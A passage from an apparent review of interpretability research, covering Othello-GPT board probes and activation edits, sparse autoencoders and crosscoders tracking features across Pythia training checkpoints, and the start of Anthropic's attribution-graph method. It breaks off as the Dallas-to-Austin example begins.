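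Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers at each position. Li and colleagues trained one copy on about 112,000 games from human championships and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The move rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

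The synthetic network might have memorised its games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a new network on data that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it about a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with that opening, the new network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had an error on the synthetic network that fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. Their lowest error on the championship network was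 9.4%.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, such as a white disc on E6, and changed the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. If x is the activation vector, B′ the edited board, p the probe and L its error, each step of the edit is:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

To change a disc in the board state encoded by the network, Li and colleagues used gradient steps, as in training, but changed the activations and kept the weights fixed. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise restored the original disc from information at earlier positions. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the edit reduced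 the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the correct moves for the unreachable positions from examples of them.

The linear probes had failed because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Write the owner of a disc as +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the turn as +1 for Black and −1 for White. The colour is then:

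colour = owner × turn

If the network stores whether a piece belongs to the player about to move separately from which colour is moving, a linear probe cannot recover the piece's colour, because it can add the two values but not multiply them, although a probe with a hidden layer can. A linear probe that labels pieces "mine" or "yours" needs only the first value.

Nanda and colleagues used the synthetic network's released weights and measured accuracy at eight successive points in the network:

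| Point | Linear, black/white/empty | Hidden layer, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 63.4% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 74.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The linear probe also made it simpler to edit the network's board state. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, with no repeated optimisation. This left an average of 0.10 errors, close to the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the idea that the network tracks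 ownership rather than colour.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares are empty, the network may have simpler circuits that do not need the whole board. The network still uses the board at that stage, since editing its representation of the board changed its predictions as intended. All of these measurements come from the same finished weights, so they show the order of computation within a single prediction and do not show that the network learned legal moves before it learned the board.

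### What the untrained network rules out

Li and colleagues examined only one other point in training, the start, which they represented with a randomly initialised copy of the network. This control tests whether a probe could compute the board state without relying on anything the network learned.

The control makes it unlikely that the probes worked out the board themselves. After the seventh layer, probes with a hidden layer had an error of 26.2% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one. The type of probe and the amount of data were the same in both cases, so training must have changed the activations in a way that made the board much easier to read. The control also explains why Li and colleagues called the linear result poor. The best linear error on the trained network was 20.4%, but the random network already gave 27.6% at the same layer.

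A trained network could still leave part of the calculation to the probe, for example by storing the moves in a more convenient form. The later linear probes make this less likely because they can do little calculation of their own. Nanda and colleagues also ran a control on a random network, but theirs is harder to interpret. Its accuracy was only 34–37%, below the 61.8% they got without a network by guessing each square's most common state at that point in a game. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right 71–73% of the time on a random network, which makes their control the more demanding comparison, and the main result passes it.

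"Emergent" in the titles of both papers means that the representation arose through training, although nobody built it in. Under the removal test, the initialisation control is essential to this claim, because the final weights cannot show what training added. The control is corroborating for the claims that the finished network contains a readable board and uses it to choose moves, because the edits support those claims without it.

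Neither paper offers evidence about when the representation formed, whether it formed gradually or suddenly, or whether it formed before the model learned to predict legal moves.

### One board or many local rules

Researchers disagree about whether this representation amounts to a world model, partly because the network may compute the board with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that studied induction heads) describes an example from earlier work. One neuron in the second layer fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the representation towards "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4. The rule covers one small part of the board and can be wrong, since the discs on B4 and C4 may already belong to the other player.

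Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of the squares, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

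They then used ablation to check that the rules describe what the neurons do. For each square, they chose two lines that would make it a legal move, such as one diagonal and one horizontal, and removed the neurons that the trees linked to one of them. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points when that line made it legal and by 3.1 points when the other line did. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the relevant positions and 0.76% of the control positions. The rules are therefore specific, but the move kept more than 1% of its probability in most relevant positions, which suggests that other mechanisms support the same prediction.

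Local rules and a board representation are compatible. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the model cannot update the board one move at a time within a single prediction. It has to calculate the board largely in parallel, and many local rules whose errors cancel are a plausible way to do that. Singh and colleagues found that the result is stored in one place, as far as linear probes can detect. When they removed the directions their probes used after layer 5 and trained new probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. This suggests that many rules feed a single linear representation.

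This leaves open whether the network treats the board consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual test, whether the top prediction is legal, is weak. In a version of Connect-4 where players fill a tall grid, for example, a model that picks columns at random nearly always makes a legal move, because any column with space is legal and columns are rarely full. They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, the continuations it allows should differ in the same way the legal ones do.

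Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to the two original Othello networks. The synthetic network did well on both, and the championship network did poorly, often failing to treat different openings that reach the same board as equivalent. When the researchers forced unexpected moves into a game, the synthetic network continued almost perfectly while the championship network failed immediately. Earlier tests had not shown this difference. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on random data recover more structure. But the synthetic network also trained on nearly 180 times as many games, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of randomness from that of quantity. Training a network on 112,000 random games, to match the championship network, would help separate them.

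The same research group reached a less favourable result with a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether networks trained on Othello moves use the board when they learn something new. The researchers randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small sample of labelled games, and examined its answers for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The researchers scored each property, with 1 as a perfect score.

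Prior training on Othello did not help the transformer. Its score for treating equal boards alike was 0.703, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that began the labelling task with random weights. Its score for distinguishing different boards was 0.624, compared with 0.843. Vafa and colleagues found evidence that the trained networks instead group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often predicted a board with some squares wrong but the correct set of legal moves, which they describe as recovering "enough of" the board.

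This fits the training objective, which rewards only legal moves. It also fits the high probe accuracies better than it first appears, because at 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of boards would have at least one wrong square if errors were independent. However, the 2025 study trained its own networks, and it reports in one place that their top predictions were legal about 90% of the time and in another nearly 100%. The first figure is well below the original synthetic network's 99.99%, so the two results may concern networks of different quality. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it tests how a network learns, while the probes and edits test what it already computes.

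Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, take the opposite view. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. To compare the models' internal representations, Yuan and Søgaard looked for linear maps from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%, and they regard this as stronger evidence than the probes for a shared model of the board.

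The evidence is weaker than they suggest. They measured similarity only in models trained on 20,000 games, and those models still made illegal predictions 24–38% of the time on synthetic games. They also compared final-layer activations, which directly determine the next move, so two models could be similar there because they predict similar moves, without sharing a representation of the board. Li and colleagues edited a single square in the network's representation and predicted the consequences, which is more direct evidence that the network represents the board.

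Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "world model" means. The synthetic Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, which is enough for Li and colleagues. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed that a network must also use the board as its basis for learning new tasks, and there is little evidence that Othello training produces a network that does.

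### What checkpoints could decide

None of these studies reports the accuracy of board probes at intermediate checkpoints. The closest is the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, which tracks how well a network reconstructs the board while researchers fine-tune it for that new task, rather than during its original training. Yuan and Søgaard trained models on datasets of different sizes and found that GPT-2's rate of illegal predictions on synthetic games fell from 49.2% with 2,000 games to 10.4% with 2 million and below 0.1% with the full set. They did not measure whether the board representation also improved with more data.

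At each checkpoint, an experiment would need to measure how often the network predicts legal moves, how accurately a probe recovers the board state, and how much editing that state inside the network changes the predictions. Researchers would have to retrain the probes at every checkpoint because the directions that represent a square may change during training.

If a probe could read the board before the network predicted legal moves accurately, this would fit the view that the network needs the board to predict well. If accuracy rose first, the network must have begun with rules that bypass the board, such as favouring empty squares next to occupied ones. The editing measurement would show when the network started to rely on the board, possibly after a probe could first read it. If all three measurements rose together, they could still have a common cause, as induction heads and in-context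 learning could.

Checkpoints could also show whether the network learns the rules one at a time or improves on many squares at once. They could test the account of the world model's origin that the word "emergent" implies, but they could not settle whether the finished network has a world model, because that depends on what the final weights compute. The experiment would be relatively easy to run, since the network has only 25 million parameters and Li and colleagues have published their code.

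### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers had already followed concepts through the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns games such as chess by playing against itself. In 2021, Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed its network for human chess concepts at many stages of training and at different depths. They found that many of the concepts became readable between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, which they could not have seen without checkpoints saved during training.

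McGrath and colleagues plotted which concepts a probe could read, at what point in training, and in which layer. Li and colleagues used the same format for Othello-GPT but replaced training time with probe size, so their plots show how hard the board is to read but not when it became readable.

The two results also concern different kinds of knowledge. AlphaZero's designers built in the structure of the board and the rules of chess, so it did not have to infer the position from a list of moves, as Othello-GPT did. McGrath and colleagues studied concepts that help a player win. The timing of those concepts in AlphaZero therefore does not predict when a representation of the board would appear in Othello-GPT.

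## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Li and colleagues could use the rules of Othello to decide which 64 squares to probe for, but nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that searches a model's activations for features without labels chosen in advance. The best-known SAE results came from finished models. Later studies applied the same idea to checkpoints, which is harder because the features change during training.

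### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several things, which makes neural networks harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers along the others.

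Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. It can place their directions at 0°, 120° and 240° around a circle. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each of the others is cos 120°, or −0.5. The next layer can discard negative readings, so they cause no errors. If two features are active with strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active with strength 1, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

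Superposition therefore helps only when features are seldom active at the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this point and suggests using it to find the features. If only a few are active on any input, researchers can look for directions that combine, a few at a time, to rebuild every activation vector.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

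An SAE does this in two steps, and its training minimises a loss with two terms:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

Here x is the activation vector, and f lists the strengths of the features, which usually far outnumber the entries of x. The encoder, on the first line, computes these strengths, and the ReLU function sets negative ones to zero. The decoder, on the second line, rebuilds x as x̂ by summing the feature directions, weighted by their strengths. Column i of the decoder matrix, W_dec,i, is the direction of feature i, and the columns together form the dictionary.

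The first term of L is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, the SAE could shrink all the strengths and lengthen all the directions, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of features, such as the 32 strongest.

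Training an SAE leaves the language model unchanged and requires only activations from a single set of the model's weights.

### Features in finished models

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work. One feature responded to base64, a format that writes computer data as letters and digits. When the researchers artificially activated this feature, the model produced base64 text, and when they activated a feature for Arabic script, it produced Arabic text. This intervention, called steering, shows that a feature affects the output and does not merely correlate with something in the input.

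*Towards Monosemanticity* also reports that features split into families as the dictionary grew from 512 features to more than 131,000. For example, a single base64 feature in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, each with a narrower role that the researchers could still interpret. The number of features found therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary, so "more than 4,000" is not a count of the features the layer contains.

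In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and sparse autoencoders have since produced dictionaries with millions of features. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or by asking another language model to describe the feature from those passages.

This early work studied finished models. Activations from the final weights are enough to support its main claims, that a feature responds to Arabic script and that activating it changes the output. Checkpoints would help answer other questions, such as when the feature formed or whether it replaced an earlier one that did the same job.

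### Random weights and different seeds

Initialisation controls have given mixed results for SAE features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through Pythia's training and found that some were already present at step 0. They credit Bricken and colleagues and Heap and colleagues (2025) with establishing that such features exist. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, most features in the first two layers date from initialisation. Features in early layers often respond to a single token, and random weights already keep different tokens distinct.

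Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, cite a 2024 study of board-game models, led by Karvonen, as evidence that SAEs work poorly on fully random models. This can be consistent with finding interpretable features in random networks if those networks contain features for individual tokens but none for properties that a network has to compute, such as the state of a board. In that case, an interpretable feature is weak evidence that the model learned something, and stronger evidence if the feature depends on context.

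The dictionary also depends on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose fitted SAEs to the same data with different seeds and found that the dictionaries contained partly different features. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAEs fitted to different language models learn mostly similar features, which resemble one another more than they resemble their own model's neurons. The two results are compatible, because dictionaries of thousands of features can be mostly similar and still have many differences.

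The quality of a dictionary's fit doesn't show whether its individual features are reproducible. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a dictionary five times to the output weights of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, changing only the seed. All five explained 77.6% of the variance and used about 204 features at a time. Broad statistics also agreed, such as the share of features that were strong early in training and then faded, which ranged from 45.6% to 46.1%. Findings about a whole dictionary may therefore be reproducible even when findings about one of its features are not.

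### One dictionary for several checkpoints

The simplest way to study features through training is to fit a separate SAE to each checkpoint. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used SAEs across checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and found that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size. But separate dictionaries don't share a numbering, so feature 1,200 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 1,200 at the next. Differences between seeds also make it harder to tell whether two similar features are the same one.

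A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to several sets of activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, chiefly to follow features that extend across layers. For checkpoints, the input is the same text passed through each saved copy of the model. If x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c, the computation is:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

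x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖

All the checkpoints share one list of feature strengths, f, but each has its own decoder. Feature i can therefore point in different directions at steps 1,000 and 100,000 while keeping the same index.

The length of a feature's direction, called its decoder norm, indicates whether the feature is present at a checkpoint. If nothing in a checkpoint's activations corresponds to the feature, a long direction there would worsen the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

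r_i = ‖W_dec,i^2‖ / (‖W_dec,i^1‖ + ‖W_dec,i^2‖)

An r_i near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, near 1 means it belongs to the second, and near 0.5 means they share it. For example, if the norms are 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, r_i is 0.9, so the feature appeared mostly after the first checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues tested this interpretation of the decoder norm. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the feature was active. The probes' errors and the decoder norms had an average correlation of −0.867, so a probe trained independently of the crosscoder tended to make larger errors at checkpoints where the feature's norm was small.

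### Grammar features after accuracy stops improving

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. They fitted a crosscoder with 16,384 features to the middle layer at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

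A feature can be present without affecting the task, so they added a measure of influence. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at one checkpoint by its total over all three. The resulting shares, which they call the relative indirect effect, show when a feature mattered for agreement:

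| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the influential features tend to respond to particular words and fragments, while later ones respond to grammatical classes. Features continued to appear and gain influence between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, after accuracy had stopped improving. A researcher with only the accuracy curve would have concluded that the model had finished learning agreement, and one with only the final weights would not have known that word-specific features came first.

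Bayazit and colleagues report a similar shift in BLOOM, a multilingual model with public checkpoints, with features for single languages merging into features that several languages share. At the last checkpoint, the ten most influential features for different languages overlapped more than earlier in training, especially among languages in Latin script. However, a feature for "boss" in five languages, including English and Hindi, was already as influential at 6 billion tokens as at 55 billion. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages also came from features for punctuation and brackets.

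The influence shares are estimates from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that these do not guarantee a causal relationship. The shares also discard the sign of the effect, so a feature that pushed the model towards the wrong verb early in training and the right one later would look as if it had always contributed. Dahiya and Blondin found such reversals in the heads that copy names in Pythia, so the sign has to be checked separately. People assigned the labels in the table by reading examples, which is partly subjective.

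### Two phases of learning

Ge and colleagues covered the start of training in more detail. They used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Most features followed one of two courses. Initialisation features were present in the random network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times afterwards. Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Some appeared abruptly and others slowly, so feature formation is not just a series of small phase changes.

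The model's loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few features are forming. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first goes through a statistical learning phase, in which it learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. They measured these frequencies in 10 million tokens of text and compared them with the model's predictions. The gap between the two closed rapidly early in training. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using these frequencies alone.

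In the feature learning phase that follows, the model reduces its loss further by forming sparse features in superposition. Ge and colleagues supported this by estimating how much of the activation space the features occupy. The total shrank, then grew around the turning point, and eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the model compressing the initialisation features to make room for emergent ones.

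The evidence for two phases is a coincidence in timing, as it was for induction heads in the largest models Olsson and colleagues studied. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that very early checkpoints are often hard to reconstruct sparsely and that features from them are harder to interpret, so the scarcity of features before step 1,000 may partly reflect the limits of the crosscoder.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token emerged at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the mechanism of an induction head. But step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens into training, while Xu found strong induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia by 6 billion tokens. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a head and the corresponding features in a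 middle layer do not necessarily appear at the same time.

More complex features also tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that spans many contexts). The correlation between these ratings and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

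Finally, they connected the features to behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the 160-million-parameter model first acquired features for plural nouns, then features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb. At different times, each of three later features contributed most to the right answer. Removing a few tens of features consistently disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. Tigges and colleagues found a similar turnover among attention heads while the overall algorithm remained stable.

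### Which early features survive

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, then matched the features. They ran every SAE on the same 20,000 token positions and paired features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as surviving if an unbroken chain of these matches linked it to the end of training.

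A feature's firing entropy at step 1,000 strongly predicted whether it would survive to the end of training. Firing entropy is higher for features that are active across many different tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, 43% of the top quarter by entropy survived, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad features persist because they receive training signal from more positions. Another possible explanation is that SAEs find broad features more reliably. Two SAEs fitted to identical data learn partly different features, so the next checkpoint's SAE could miss a narrow feature that is still in the model, and the analysis would count it as dead. Matching two SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint with different seeds would show how many deaths the method reports when the model hasn't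 changed.

Stecher and colleagues then selected the most persistent features, those that stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and called them carriers. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger one had 49. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were present by step 1,000. Removing all 51 from the finished model raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 features that were equally broad in scope at the end of training but less persistent raised it by 0.57 nats, and removing 52 narrow features had almost no effect.

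This comparison is the strongest evidence that a feature's history matters, since the first two groups look alike at the final checkpoint. But the 95% intervals for their effects overlap, at 0.51 to 1.26 nats and 0.27 to 0.90. The separation is clearer in the larger model, where the effect was 0.52 nats for the carriers and 0.14 for the less persistent broad features, although the narrow features had a larger effect than the less persistent broad ones, at 0.24.

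The features that matter most are also hard to interpret. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 carriers and rate its confidence in each label. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Many of these respond to character-encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32, which include readable features for legal boilerplate and sentence openings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats, so a study that kept only interpretable features would have missed nearly the whole effect.

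Stecher and colleagues also claim that a simple classifier can identify future carriers from their activity at step 1,000. Given one future carrier and one other feature, it ranks the carrier higher about four times out of five. But it would not let anyone list the carriers in advance, because they make up only 1.2% of features. In the smaller model, four of its top 37 candidates were carriers, which is nine times better than chance.

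### When the units of description change

An SAE fitted to a finished model may not work on its earlier checkpoints. He and colleagues tested this with the unembedding matrix, which converts the network's last vector into logits and has one row for each token. They fitted an SAE to the rows of the final matrix in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, then used it to rebuild the same matrix at earlier training steps. It fitted the final matrix well but failed on early ones.

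SAEs fitted separately to each checkpoint could reconstruct the matrix throughout training, but they used 11–14% of their features for each token, and the same feature number did not refer to the same feature in different SAEs. A crosscoder fitted to 32 checkpoints used 1.9–3.5% of its features, and its explained variance was within 10 percentage points of the SAEs' at every checkpoint.

The failure likely occurred because a dictionary is a list of directions, and features' directions change during training. If a feature's direction rotates by 90°, a reading along its old direction gives zero, even if the model still represents the same thing. Ge and colleagues found that most features in a middle layer's activations rotated by nearly 90° around step 1,000, then continued to rotate more slowly.

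The waves in the modular addition network kept the same meaning throughout training, but a language model's features have no definition independent of the model. An analyst who uses the final model's features to measure an early checkpoint may therefore report that a concept is absent when the checkpoint only stores it differently.

Crosscoders solve part of this problem by identifying a feature by the inputs it responds to. They keep one pattern of activity for all checkpoints but allow the feature's direction to change. Stecher and colleagues offer some support for this choice. By step 1,000, their carriers' patterns of activity already resembled the final ones, while their directions were about as far from the final directions as random ones would be. But these carriers were selected for stable activity, and other features may behave differently. If a feature for "woman" gradually widened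 into one for all nouns for people, a crosscoder would tend to describe the change as one feature fading and another appearing, so it cannot easily distinguish a concept that developed from one that was replaced.

The number of features a model appears to discard during training can also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. In the main crosscoder that He and colleagues fitted to the output weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted another to the same model, starting at step 256, the share was 0.02%.

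The same matrix also affects researchers' estimates of when a behaviour emerges in training. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", applying the step-1,000 checkpoint's own unembedding matrix to the last hidden vector of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at that step gives "is" a higher score than "are". Applying the final unembedding matrix to the same vector reverses the order. Across a set of such prompts, using the final matrix raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. Accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depended on the final matrix's orientation.

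Probes give clearer evidence that the information appears before the behavior. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone stayed near chance, so the model had computed the subject's number but its outputs did not yet reflect it. Researchers who date a capability by the model's answers may therefore be dating when the output weights began to use information the model already had.

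## Attribution graphs of language model computations

An attribution graph traces how one feature leads to another on a single prompt, which a dictionary of features does not show. Researchers compute the graph from a model's finished weights. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and develops it partly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released five months earlier.

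### Replacing the MLPs

The method begins with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the vector entering an MLP and predicts the vector coming out. Its features therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the true output of the MLP there, the computation and the training loss are:

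a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The sparsity penalty uses a tanh function, which levels off, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%.

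The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for the original model's MLPs and keeps its attention unchanged. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often is an unreliable guide to any particular answer.

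### Freezing the network for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate, local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scale factors used in normalisation, which rescales vectors before a component uses them. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

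With these parts frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold. The effect of one feature on another's input is linear, and the edge between a source feature s and a target feature t has the weight:

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature, d_{s,ℓ} is the direction that feature writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream connect the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer. The sum covers every layer from the source's layer through the one before the target's.

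A feature's input is the sum of the contributions entering it. Suppose one source has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 per unit, another has strength 3 and a weight of −0.2 per unit, and the error terms contribute 0.1. The feature's input is then 2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5, and the feature is active if its threshold is below 1.5.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so most have to go. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is:

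B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A person then labels the remaining features and sorts related ones into groups called supernodes.

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing a group of features and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. These tests are only partly independent of the graph, because the researchers keep attention frozen and hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which nearly guarantees that direct effects will match. The effects further downstream, especially on the output, are more informative. The researchers also tend to use the range of layers that gives the largest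 effect, and they often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value because setting it to zero changes too little.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph to find out whether it had memorised the answer from a similar sentence or first identified the state and then its capital.

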